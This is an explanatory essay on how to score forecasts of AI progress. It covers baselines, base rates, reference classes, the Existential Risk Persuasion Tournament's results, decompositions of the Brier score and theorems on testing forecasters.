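For questions with numeric answers, Metaculus used the equivalent of 50%, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range. This baseline had an average CRPS of 0.172, on ranges rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while the community did better, at 0.096. How hard the baseline is to beat depends on how the range was set. An even spread scores 0.083 if the result lands in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it lands at either end, so a range that extends much too far on one side makes the baseline easy to beat.

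It can also be impossible to beat the 50% baseline by much. If a question writer chooses every threshold so that the chance of a yes lies between 40% and 60%, the best possible forecaster has an expected Brier score of at least 0.24, which gives a skill score of at most 0.04.

### The base rate

A forecaster who gives every question the same probability c, when a share p of the events happen, scores

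p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The best constant forecast is the base rate p, which scores p(1 − p). Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, define skill as improvement over the best naive prediction, which depends on the loss from errors as well as the base rate. That prediction is the base rate for someone graded by the Brier score, but for someone who has to act on a plain yes or no, it is always yes or always no, whichever leads to the smaller loss over time.

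Beating the base rate shows that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones within the set, which is a much better sign of judgment than beating 50%. But nobody knew the 60% base rate in forecaster A's table when she made her forecasts. Someone who expected 40% of the events to happen, and forecast 40% for each, would have scored 0.28, which gives A a skill score of 0.20 against that baseline. With a 30% forecast for each event, the baseline score would have been 0.33 and A's skill score 0.32.

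Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that taking the base rate from the scored sample makes skill look too low, because the baseline has been fitted to the outcomes it is supposed to predict. The effect grows as the sample shrinks. With one question, the hindsight base rate is 0% or 100% and always gets a perfect score. With ten independent events that each have a 50% chance, the hindsight base rate scores 0.225 on average, while the best expected score for a forecast made in advance is 0.25.

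One remedy is to compute the rate for each question from all the other questions. For A's set, that baseline scores 0.296, which raises her skill score from 0.06 to 0.24. But this overcorrects, because leaving out a question's outcome always moves its baseline away from that outcome. Hamill and Juras think the ideal source for the rate is a long record of independent data, which weather forecasters often have and AI forecasters don't.

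### Which past events count

Suppose the question is whether an AI system will, by the end of next year, perform some task that no AI can perform today. Calculating a base rate from earlier data requires a reference class, the set of past events that count as similar, and several reference classes are plausible.

One reference class is the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The scorer judged that AI could do 10 of them five and a half years later, which implies a 6.6% chance per year for each task if the chance is constant. He thought any count from 7 to 15 was defensible, which gives a range of 4.4% to 10.9%. Another class is the upgrades that OpenAI might have made to its risk ratings in 2025. Three of the four questions settled, all of them yes, so anyone who used that class for next year's question would start near 100%. A compromise baseline of 50% scores 0.25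 whatever happens, while a baseline of 6.6% scores 0.004 if the task remains undone and 0.87 if an AI does it.

Neither class is obviously right. The 2016 tasks come from a period of slower progress, and the three ratings come from one company in one year. A class limited to recent, closely similar events has too few to give a stable rate, while a wider class includes events with other causes. Metaculus's AI category, for example, includes questions about funding, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields as well as capabilities. Metaculus says the best reference class for judging track records is an open question.

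Base rates are harder to estimate for AI than for weather because they change more. A weather station's records from thirty years ago are still useful for estimating how often it rains there in May, but how often AI passed tests in 2018 is a poor guide to 2026. The choice of questions also matters, because people write questions about events that seem uncertain and interesting at the time, and those may happen more or less often than events in general. A scorer can't remove these problems, but can compute the skill score under two or three reference classes fixed in advance and publish all the results. If the sign changes from one class to another, the results don't show that the forecaster beat the base rate.

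### False skill from mixing questions

A pooled base rate can make a forecaster who knows very little look excellent. For example, a set of 100 questions about AI might contain 50 about whether some dramatic political event will happen, such as a government taking over an AI company, and 50 about whether the record on some benchmark will rise. If 10% of the political questions and 90% of the benchmark questions settle yes, half of all the events happen, so the pooled baseline assigns 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows only the two group rates assigns 10% to every political question and 90% to every benchmark question. She scores 0.09 on both groups, so her skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

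Hamill and Juras found this effect after getting suspiciously good results for weather forecasts. They illustrate it with two small islands on an imaginary planet, where the weather is unpredictable beyond each island's usual climate. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and forecast whether the temperature would be above zero, using random draws from the island's climate that were unrelated to that day's weather. When the islands had the same average temperature, the skill score was correctly zero. As they made one island warmer and the other colder, the score kept rising, although the forecasts were still random draws.

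Pooling locations also raised the score in real data. Hamill and Juras evaluated 25 winters of rain forecasts for the continental United States with another skill measure, the equitable threat score. The result was 0.415 when they pooled every location, and about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained there and averaged the groups' scores.

The natural fix is to compute a separate baseline for each group, which lowers the 0.64 in the AI example to 0. There are two ways to combine the groups afterwards, and they can give different results. Suppose a forecaster has no skill on 50 rare events with a base rate of 4%, where she and the baseline both score 0.038. On 50 events with a base rate of 50%, she scores 0.15 and the baseline scores 0.25, so her skill score is 0.40. Adding up the Brier scores across groups before calculating skill gives 0.35, because the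 events with a 50% base rate make up most of the totals. Averaging the two skill scores gives 0.20. The average is closer to what most people mean by skill across topics, but it is unstable when a group is small or its events are very rare.

Hamill and Juras also suggest changing the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for example by asking whether the temperature will be above the island's own median. For AI, a question writer could set each benchmark threshold at the value that past trends give a 50% chance of being reached. They also recommend running the baseline forecasts through the whole calculation to see whether they come out with zero skill, an easy check that applies to any scoring method.

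Whether the 0.64 is entirely false depends on how obvious the groups were. On the imaginary planet they were obvious, because everyone knows which island they live on. But if experts in 2022 disagreed about whether benchmark records would keep rising, a forecaster who put those questions at 90% deserves credit for it, and would get none when scored against a baseline that already includes the 90%.

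### No change

A no-change forecast is a prediction that things will stay as they are. On questions about whether something new will happen by a deadline, this means giving every event a probability of 0%, so the Brier score is the share of events that happened. This baseline can be very hard or very easy to beat. If 3% of the events in a set happen, it scores 0.03, and a forecaster who gives each event 10% does worse, at 0.034. In forecaster A's set, where six of ten events happened, it scores 0.60, and her skill score against it is +0.63.

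For AI capabilities, no change is usually a weak opponent. The numeric questions of the AI Digest survey for 2025 allow a direct test, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the value at the time of the forecasts as well as the result. Since the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the result, the ratio of two misses gives a skill score:

| Question | Miss of no-change forecast | Miss of median forecast | Skill of the median over no change |
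|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.52 | 0.03 | +0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 points | 7.1 points | +0.23 |
| Cybench | 47 points | 20 points | +0.57 |
| OSWorld | 48.1 points | 12.6 points | +0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 16.7 points | 0.7 points | +0.96 |
| Combined annualized revenue | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion | +0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.2 points | 1.4 points | about −5 |

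The respondents beat a no-change baseline on every benchmark and on revenue, even on Cybench, which they badly underestimated. They did much worse than the baseline on public opinion, which hardly moved. Their skill score there was −5, but they missed by little more than one percentage point, so the score mostly reflects how small the baseline's miss was.

The result also depends on the date of the value used for the no-change forecast. The figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath use the scores of o3, which came out partway through the survey. If the no-change forecast uses the earlier SWE-bench record of 55% instead, it misses by 25.9 points, and the respondents' skill rises from 0.23 to 0.73. A fair baseline uses the latest value that the forecaster could have seen.

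### Trend extrapolation

Trend extrapolation is the most demanding mechanical baseline for AI, and beating it shows that a forecaster saw an acceleration or a slowdown coming. It also involves the most hidden choices. On the revenue question in the AI Digest survey, someone extending the trend could have either doubled or tripled the starting figure. Tripling the corrected figure gives a forecast that is off by $11.2 billion. The median respondent was off by $14.4 billion, for a skill score of −0.29 against that baseline. Doubling the corrected figure gives $12.8 billion, which is off by $17.6 billion, and the median respondent's skill score becomes +0.18.

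Epoch AI noticed that respondents with middling RE-Bench forecasts relied on past rates of improvement. They apparently extrapolated those rates differently and got different answers. Benchmarks also have ceilings. The limits listed in the survey put the best attainable average on RE-Bench at about 1.82, but some respondents forecast more than that. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores climb quickly through the middle of the scale and then flatten near 90%, but the best score ended the year at 80.9%. A straight-line extrapolation from a benchmark's steepest stretch will overshoot if scores have started to flatten.

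A trend line also gives a single number, but a Brier score is calculated from a probability, so the scorer has to add a spread around the line, ideally based on how far the same method missed in the past. Suppose the line puts a benchmark at 60% at the end of the year and the question is whether it will pass 65%. If past misses had a standard deviation of 10 points, the baseline's probability is 31%. With 20 points it is 40%. With no spread it is 0%, which makes the baseline easy to beat whenever the benchmark passes 65%.

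Linear extrapolation has sometimes predicted AI progress well. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the Institute projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 it judged that parity had probably arrived, a few months earlier than projected and well inside the interval. But an outcome can easily fall inside an interval two years wide, and a forecaster would have had to be considerably more precise to beat this baseline.

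### Markets and crowds

A market price or a crowd's forecast combines what many people know, including the base rate and the trend. Beating it consistently is stronger evidence of skill than beating any of the other baselines, because it means the forecaster had information the crowd lacked or used the same information better.

Very few forecasters beat the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus tested 527 entries on the leaderboard, each with at least 50 settled market questions, and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast. The median forecast scored 0.083 on 57 questions, compared with 0.100 for the market, which gives a skill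 score of 0.17.

Without the market price, the benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, close to the 50 they would have earned by always saying 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but simply repeating it would have earned 70.9. So an AI may score respectably on market questions and still do worse than if it had copied the price.

The date of the price makes a large difference to this baseline. ForecastBench compares entries with the price on the day the forecasts are due, which none of the entrants had seen. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both that price and the one from ten days earlier, the later price scored 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843, so ten more days of news gave the later price a skill score of 0.09 relative to the earlier one. The problem is worse over years. In Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question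 about a benchmark of competition mathematics, the crowd's median was 95% when the question closed in January 2025, and the result was 94.8%. Comparing that median with a forecast from 2022 would be pointless, because by 2025 the crowd could look up most of the answer.

A crowd can be a poor baseline for other reasons. That MATH question drew only 75 forecasters in three years, so its crowd forecast may reflect only a few people's opinions. A good forecaster who belongs to the crowd is also partly compared with herself. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100, so a forecaster can come close to the market on them by agreeing that the outcome is nearly certain. ForecastBench also uses the price to adjust for each question's difficulty when comparing forecasters.

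### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test of human forecasters against simple baselines on questions that include AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The participants forecast 172 questions about the coming years and the rest of the century, debated with one another, and then forecast again.

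According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. The hope was that accuracy on the early questions would help show whose long-run views deserved more trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. These covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The questions used different units, such as dollars per kilogram, test scores and dates, so raw scores could not simply be averaged. The paper instead gives differences in accuracy in standard deviations, where one standard deviation takes a forecaster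 from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. This scale measures accuracy only relative to other forecasters, so it doesn't convert into a Brier score or a skill score.

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

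After months of argument, the individual experts and proven forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

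The Institute points out that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, which makes the result less damning. On such questions, forecasting "no change" is close to the best anyone can do. The algorithms also did well by comparison because forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

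AI went the other way, and both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
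| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Squaring the gaps would give "Brier scores" of 0.82 and 0.58, but these would not be fair scores. The events in the table are defined by what happened, so every answer is yes and a forecaster who said 100% to everything would score best. It is better to look at the probabilities a forecaster gave to AI reaching at least the level it did reach. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these should average around 50% over many separate questions. If this is the right way to read the table, an average of 9.7% is low and 24.6% is less so. However, the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not four separate questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same underestimation in other forecasts of AI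 benchmarks, a pattern that matters for shared shocks.

The algorithms' success must have depended heavily on the questions that were not about AI. A no-change forecast would have failed on all four outcomes in the table, because the benchmark scores rose steeply and no AI had reached gold level at the Olympiad in 2022. The Institute's comparison covers all 38 questions together, so a baseline can score better overall while scoring worse on AI. In an invented example, a no-change forecast averages 0.05 on 34 slow-moving questions and 0.60 on four about AI, while a participant averages 0.08 and 0.40. The no-change forecast has the better overall score, 0.108 against 0.114, although the participant did much better on AI.

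Trend extrapolation probably held up better on AI, since the trends were steep, but the participants did not simply follow them. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their expectations for spending on AI training with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year and experts 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over three years, spending would grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at the superforecasters' rates and 2.4 to 7 at Epoch's.

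In the tournament, a forecast of no change was a hard baseline to beat on a mixture of topics, but that doesn't show it is hard to beat on AI questions alone. The strength of the baseline depends on the mixture, which is much the same reason that pooled questions produce false skill. The near-tie between experts and superforecasters also depends on the mixture. Experts had put more probability on the AI outcomes, while superforecasters were closer on hydrogen and carbon capture, so a different mixture could have produced a winner.

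Early accuracy has so far not helped in judging long-run views. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Readers of the 2023 announcement noted that the participants were not a random sample of experts or superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out.

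More questions settle in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave it 1% and experts 9%. If he has not, the two forecasts will score 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the question will hardly separate the groups. If he has, they will score 0.98 and 0.83, both much worse than the 0.25 that a baseline of 50% would score.

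## Splitting the score, and why the noise stays hidden

A forecaster can lose to a baseline because her probabilities are too high or too low, or because they don't distinguish the events that happen from the ones that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that measure these two faults separately. His method still leaves error and noise partly mixed, and no analysis of the outcomes alone can fully separate them.

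### Murphy's decomposition

Sort the questions into groups by the probability the forecaster gave them. For each group, find the share of events that happened. The average squared error within the group is then

(forecast − share)² + share × (1 − share)

Forecaster A put five events at 20%, and 40% of them happened, so that group's average score is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. She put another five at 70%, and 80% of them happened, which gives 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Her overall score is the mean of the two, 0.225.

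The squared gaps between forecasts and shares, 0.04 and 0.01, average 0.025. This is her calibration error, and she would have avoided it by saying 40% and 80% instead. The other parts, 0.24 and 0.16, average 0.20, and Murphy split this remainder again. If A had been unable to tell the ten events apart, both groups would have had the base rate of 60%, and the remainder would have been 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the outcome variance. In fact the share in each group was 20 points away from the base rate, and the average squared distance, 0.04, is her discrimination. So

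Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − discrimination

0.225 = 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04

A's gain over a baseline forecast of 60% every time is 0.015, her discrimination minus her calibration error. Dividing this gain by 0.24 gives her skill score of 0.06.

As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out, the outcome variance is the same for any two forecasters who answer the same questions, so it cancels when you compare their scores. On A's questions, always saying 50% has a calibration error of 0.01 and no discrimination. A gains 0.04 from discrimination but loses 0.015 because her calibration is worse, so her score is 0.025 better than that of someone who always says 50%.

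The split also explains the score of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. She discriminates perfectly, because the events she gives 0% always happen and the events she gives 100% never do, but her calibration error is 1. On A's questions she would score 0.24 + 1 − 0.24 = 1.

### How bins distort the parts

The decomposition is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are the same. Real forecasters say 62% and 67%, so analysts usually put nearby probabilities into one bin, and the parts then depend on the bins. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, regroup 123 rain forecasts from a paper of 1920. With five or more bins, the higher probabilities look about ten points too low. With two bins, much of the detail disappears. Placing each forecast at the middle of its original ten-point bin, as they do,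 gives these values for Murphy's parts:

| | Ten bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Calibration error | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Discrimination | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Total | 0.193 | 0.206 |

The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.193 no matter how they are grouped. The two-bin total differs from this score because wide bins leave out about a quarter of the discrimination.

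Narrow bins have the opposite fault. With one question in each bin, the share in every bin is 0% or 100%. The calibration error then equals the Brier score and the discrimination equals the outcome variance, even for someone who guessed at random.

Five questions in a bin are still too few to measure calibration or discrimination reliably. If A's events really had chances of 20% and 70%, her true calibration error would be zero, but the share of events that happened in each group of five would differ from those chances by luck. Her measured calibration error would average 0.037, which is more than the 0.025 she got. Someone who sorted ten 50/50 events into two groups of five at random would show discrimination of 0.025 on average, against A's 0.04. If one of the two surprises among her 20% questions had not happened, her calibration error would have dropped to 0.005 and her discrimination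 would have risen to 0.09. These figures are too weak to show that A is overcautious or discerning.

### Outcome variance is not a noise floor

Murphy called outcome variance "uncertainty", and people often take it for the part of the score that nobody could have avoided. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, for example, call it "irreducible uncertainty", although their paper also proves that the lowest possible expected score on a question is q(1 − q), where q is the chance of that particular event. Outcome variance does belong to the questions and not to the forecaster, as they say, but it depends only on the base rate, so it can be large even when there is no noise.

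Suppose that six of ten questions about whether there will be a solar eclipse on a given date have the answer yes. The outcome variance is 0.24, the same as in A's set. An astronomer would answer all ten correctly and score 0, because her discrimination would also be 0.24. Likewise, A's outcome variance would be 0.24 even if somebody could have foreseen all her outcomes. An analyst who took 0.24 for the lowest achievable score would conclude that A, at 0.225, had done better than possible.

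Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives the correct relation between the two quantities:

noise = outcome variance − variance of the best possible forecasts

"Best possible" means best given the information available. If the best forecasts for A's questions were 40% and 80%, their variance is 0.04, and subtracting that from the outcome variance gives a noise of 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. If they were 20% and 70%, the expected base rate is 45%, so the expected outcome variance is 0.2475, the variance of the forecasts is 0.0625 and the noise is 0.185. Apart from luck, the noise can't exceed the outcome variance, and it equals the outcome variance only if the best forecaster would have given every question the same probability.

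### Information loss

If A corrected her probabilities to 40% and 80%, her score on these ten questions would fall to 0.20. Murphy's method doesn't show how much of that 0.20 she could also have avoided. Perhaps 80% was the best forecast anyone could make for each event in her upper group, or perhaps the available information justified 100% for some and 60% for others, and she lumped them together. Information loss is the amount added to a score by lumping together events that could have been told apart using the available information.

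Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, build on Tasche and others to give a finer split:

expected Brier score = calibration error + information loss + noise

Here f is the forecast, c is how often the event happens among all questions that get that forecast, and q is the best forecast the available information allows. The three terms are the averages of (f − c)², (c − q)² and q(1 − q). The last two, information loss and noise, add up to Murphy's outcome variance minus discrimination, which is 0.20 for A.

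In their example, a forecaster gives 50% to every event, but half of the events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance. Half of all the events happen, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her forecast is always 40 percentage points from the best one, which adds 0.16 to her score, and the remaining 0.09 is noise. Nearly two thirds of her score of 0.25 therefore comes from not using available information, and a calibration check would not reveal this. The pooled baseline in the earlier example of benchmark and political questions had the same flaw, since it was calibrated but did not distinguish between the two kinds of question.

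Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show how to fix each fault. An analyst can remove calibration error afterwards by adjusting the probabilities, for example by changing every 20% to 40%. This can't recover lost information, because all the questions that got 20% still share the same number. To recover it, the forecaster would have to go back to the questions and look at something she had ignored.

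An analyst can show some information loss by finding a known feature that splits a group into subgroups with different outcome frequencies. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, used this idea to test neural networks that classify images and text, and found information loss in modern networks, notably on data that differed from the training data. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to 200 questions about AI, and 140 of the events happen, so she looks perfectly calibrated. But 90 of the 100 questions about benchmarks resolved yes, and only 50 of the 100 about regulation did. Within each topic the frequency is 20 points away from her forecast, so her information loss is at least 0.04. It may be larger, because the benchmark questions may differ among themselves.

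Chance differences between small groups look like lost information, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for them in their estimate. They also prove that wide bins inflate information loss, because a wide bin mixes different forecasts.

A more serious problem for AI questions is that q is the best forecast for someone who already knows how often each kind of event happens. Someone who classifies images can learn those frequencies from millions of examples. In 2022, nobody had such examples to show how often benchmark questions would resolve yes over the next three years, so part of a forecaster's measured "information loss" may come from lacking knowledge that only the outcomes could supply.

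### Splitting the noise again

The last term, noise, depends on what information counts as available. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore add a further level of information, a complete description of the state of the world, and split the noise into the uncertainty that description would resolve and the uncertainty that would remain.

Suppose the best public forecast that a lab will release a model by June is 70%. The noise given public information is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that insiders know whether the training run went well, which happens half the time. The chance of release is 95% if it went well and 45% if it didn't, so the average is still 70%. The insiders' forecasts are always 25 points away from the public one, so their knowledge lowers the expected Brier score by 0.25² = 0.0625. The noise they still face is the average of 0.0475 and 0.2475, which is 0.1475. The two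 parts add up to 0.21. Someone who knew more than the insiders could split the 0.1475 again, and there may be no natural place to stop.

| Part of the score | What would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | Correcting the probabilities after the fact |
| Information loss | Making better use of information the forecaster could have had |
| What fuller knowledge would reveal | Getting new information |
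| Intrinsic chance | Nothing |

To calculate all four parts, an analyst would need to know the true probability of each event being forecast. Simulations provide these probabilities, but a real forecasting record contains only forecasts and outcomes.

### Three worlds behind one score

The finer split shows what separates three of the possibilities raised earlier for forecaster A's ten events: real chances of 20% and 70%, real chances of 40% and 80%, and outcomes that were already determined. "Luck" in this table is the difference between her score and her expected score:

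| World | Calibration error | Information loss | Noise | Luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of 20% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.04 | 0.225 |
| Chances of 40% and 80% | 0.025 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Determined outcomes | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

There are also worlds in between, where some of the 0.20 is noise and the rest is information loss.

Picking the world that makes the record most probable does not show which world is real, because a determined world built from the answers gives any record a probability of 100%. Its perfect fit is therefore no evidence for it. A's exact sequence of outcomes has a probability of 0.15% with chances of 20% and 70%, 0.28% with chances of 40% and 80%, and 100% in the determined world.

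More questions would show whether A was miscalibrated or unlucky. If she answered 10,000 in the same way, half of them at 20%, the share of those events that happened would settle close to either 20% or 40%, with a typical error of less than one point. Even then, we would not know whether the events had real chances of 40% and 80% or were determined all along.

A lottery company draws its numbers after people have bought their tickets, whereas a printer decides which scratch cards will win before the shop sells any. If 40% of tickets win in both games, a buyer's records of wins and losses will look the same for both, even after ten million tickets. But somebody at the printing works could have known every scratch card result in advance. The buyer can tell the two games apart only by learning how they work.

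Each event happens only once, so we can't tell from its outcome how random it was. If we could rerun 2025 a thousand times, we could count how often OpenAI raised its rating for cybersecurity risk and see whether the event could have gone either way. In the one 2025 we have, the rating went up, which is consistent with a chance of 60% or of 100%.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) also note in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that outcomes alone do not reveal even whether the underlying probabilities are all 0 or 1. They add that information may be available but too hard to use. Suppose half of a set of events are certain to happen and half are certain not to, but no feasible computation can distinguish them. Then the best practical forecast is 50% for each event, which scores 0.25, while a forecaster with unlimited computing power would score 0. A better AI forecaster could therefore achieve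 a lower score than was previously practical without learning any new facts.

They propose checking whether any test from a stated collection can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecaster's probabilities, rather than whether the forecaster found the true probabilities. A strict version checks calibration in every subgroup that the tests can pick out, which would catch someone who always says 50% about two recognizable kinds of event that happen at different rates. Forecasts that pass cannot be distinguished from the true probabilities by those tests, but they may still be far from them.

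A set of scores therefore gives an upper bound on the noise, about 0.20 for A if we ignore luck, and finding information loss lowers that bound. Scores alone never give a lower bound above zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues observe that a score of 0.15 could come from the best possible forecasts, with noise near 0.15, or from poor ones, with noise near 0. Raising the lower bound requires evidence from outside the scores, such as knowledge of how the events come about.

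### Barber's theorem

Statisticians have proved versions of this limit. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers an analyst who has many past cases, each with a description and a yes/no outcome. No two descriptions are alike. The analyst wants a method that gives a range for the chance of a new event. The range must contain the true chance at least 90% of the time, whatever process produced the data.

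Barber proves that any such method must produce ranges that also contain the outcome itself, which is 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. Suppose that every event has a chance of exactly 50%. Narrow ranges around 50% would break this rule, because they contain neither 0 nor 1. Barber's formula implies that the ranges must have an average width of at least 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1, however many cases there are. An analyst with no data could do as well by reporting "somewhere between 0% and 100%" nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time.

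This is because, as with the scratch cards, a process with a 50% chance every time produces the same kind of data as one that settled each outcome in advance, so a method that has to work for both must allow for 0 and 1 as well as 50%. The limit is looser for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. If every event has a 2% chance, the minimum average width is only 0.1.

The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing. If the analyst can assume that similar cases have similar chances, she can average the outcomes of neighboring cases and get a narrow range. That assumption is reasonable for rain in the same town under similar skies. For AI questions, forecasters disagree about which past events are similar, as they did over reference classes, so the range would be only as reliable as the choice of comparison cases.

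Even knowing the form of the hidden rule does not help if there are too few cases. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) contains a theorem about two possibilities. Either the outcomes are pure coin flips, or a fixed rule completely determines each one by whether a weighted sum of many independent features is positive. With d features and √d/2 cases, no algorithm can tell the two apart with a probability above 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 400 features, this bound applies to ten cases, the number of questions that A answered. Outcomes in AI also depend on many things, including algorithms, funding, staff and what rival labs do, and few questions have been settled, although an AI question doesn't come with 400 independent features.

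### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can pass

Instead of estimating the chances, one could give the forecaster a test that only someone who knows the chances is likely to pass. Economists and statisticians have studied such tests and found that, for realistic records, they mostly don't exist.

The obvious candidate is calibration over a long series of events. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always says 50%. She is perfectly calibrated but misses the simple alternating pattern, which a tester could catch by looking only at the odd days, when it always rains. Dawid's strictest version of the test checks calibration on every subset of days that someone could have picked out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

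Forecasters who know the test can do better than always saying 50%. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's 1998 result that someone who knows nothing about the process can choose forecasts partly at random so that, whatever happens, they will eventually be calibrated. Later work extended this to stricter calibration tests.

Sandroni then proved a far more general result, which *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) explains. If a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and an informed forecaster is likely to pass it, then an uninformed forecaster can pass it with almost the same probability, whatever the data turn out to be. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the process. If the forecaster knew Nature's choice, she could report it and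 would probably pass. A theorem from game theory then guarantees that she has a single randomized strategy that does almost as well whatever Nature chooses.

Sandroni and Shmaya found one exception. If the order of events carries no information, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and the record is infinite, there is a test that an uninformed forecaster can't be sure of passing. The exception disappears for any finite record, however long. Olszewski and Sandroni built another test that works, but it requires the forecaster to say what she would have predicted after every possible history, including those that never happened. People who forecast AI progress don't provide anything like that.

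These theorems are a weaker objection to Brier scores than they may seem. They show that a strategy for passing a test exists but not how to find it, and they assume a forecaster who knows the test and is trying to beat it. They also concern a pass mark for one forecaster, not a comparison between forecasters. In the place with alternating rain, the person who always says 50% is calibrated but scores 0.25, while someone who notices the pattern scores 0. Comparing forecasters on the same questions can therefore reveal an uninformed one whom a pass mark would miss. The theorems do rule out certifying that a forecaster knew the real chances. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces pass marks with a contract that pays according to what happens, and examines whether forecasters would accept it.

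### What "true probability" means

All of this assumes that each question has an underlying chance q, which some people doubt. In 2023, Metaculus referred to a question's "true probability" while defending its record on AI questions. A reader replied that even for a coin toss, the true probability of heads is 0 or 1, because someone with all the relevant information could predict the result almost with certainty. He suggested "resilient probability" instead, meaning one that new information is unlikely to change.

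Metaculus agreed that "true probability" was a somewhat silly term, but kept it. It argued that calling a probability resilient requires specifying what information a person could reasonably obtain. If that information includes the exact starting conditions of a coin toss, only probabilities of 0 and 1 are resilient.

We can interpret q as an objective chance, a property of the event itself. The philosopher Karl Popper called this a propensity. On his account, a coin has a tendency to land heads in the way that arsenic has a tendency to kill. David Lewis, another philosopher, held that someone who learns only that an event has a 60% chance should be 60% confident that it will happen. Dawid objects that neither account gives any way to work out the chance of a particular event.

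On this view, "irreducible" refers to one quantity, the intrinsic chance in the last row of the table of four parts. It is the same for everyone, and it is zero if the world is deterministic. A lot of writing on machine learning takes this view. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) describes such uncertainty as intrinsic and "irreducible by nature". But two years later, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado wrote that the irreducible part depends on what one can observe.

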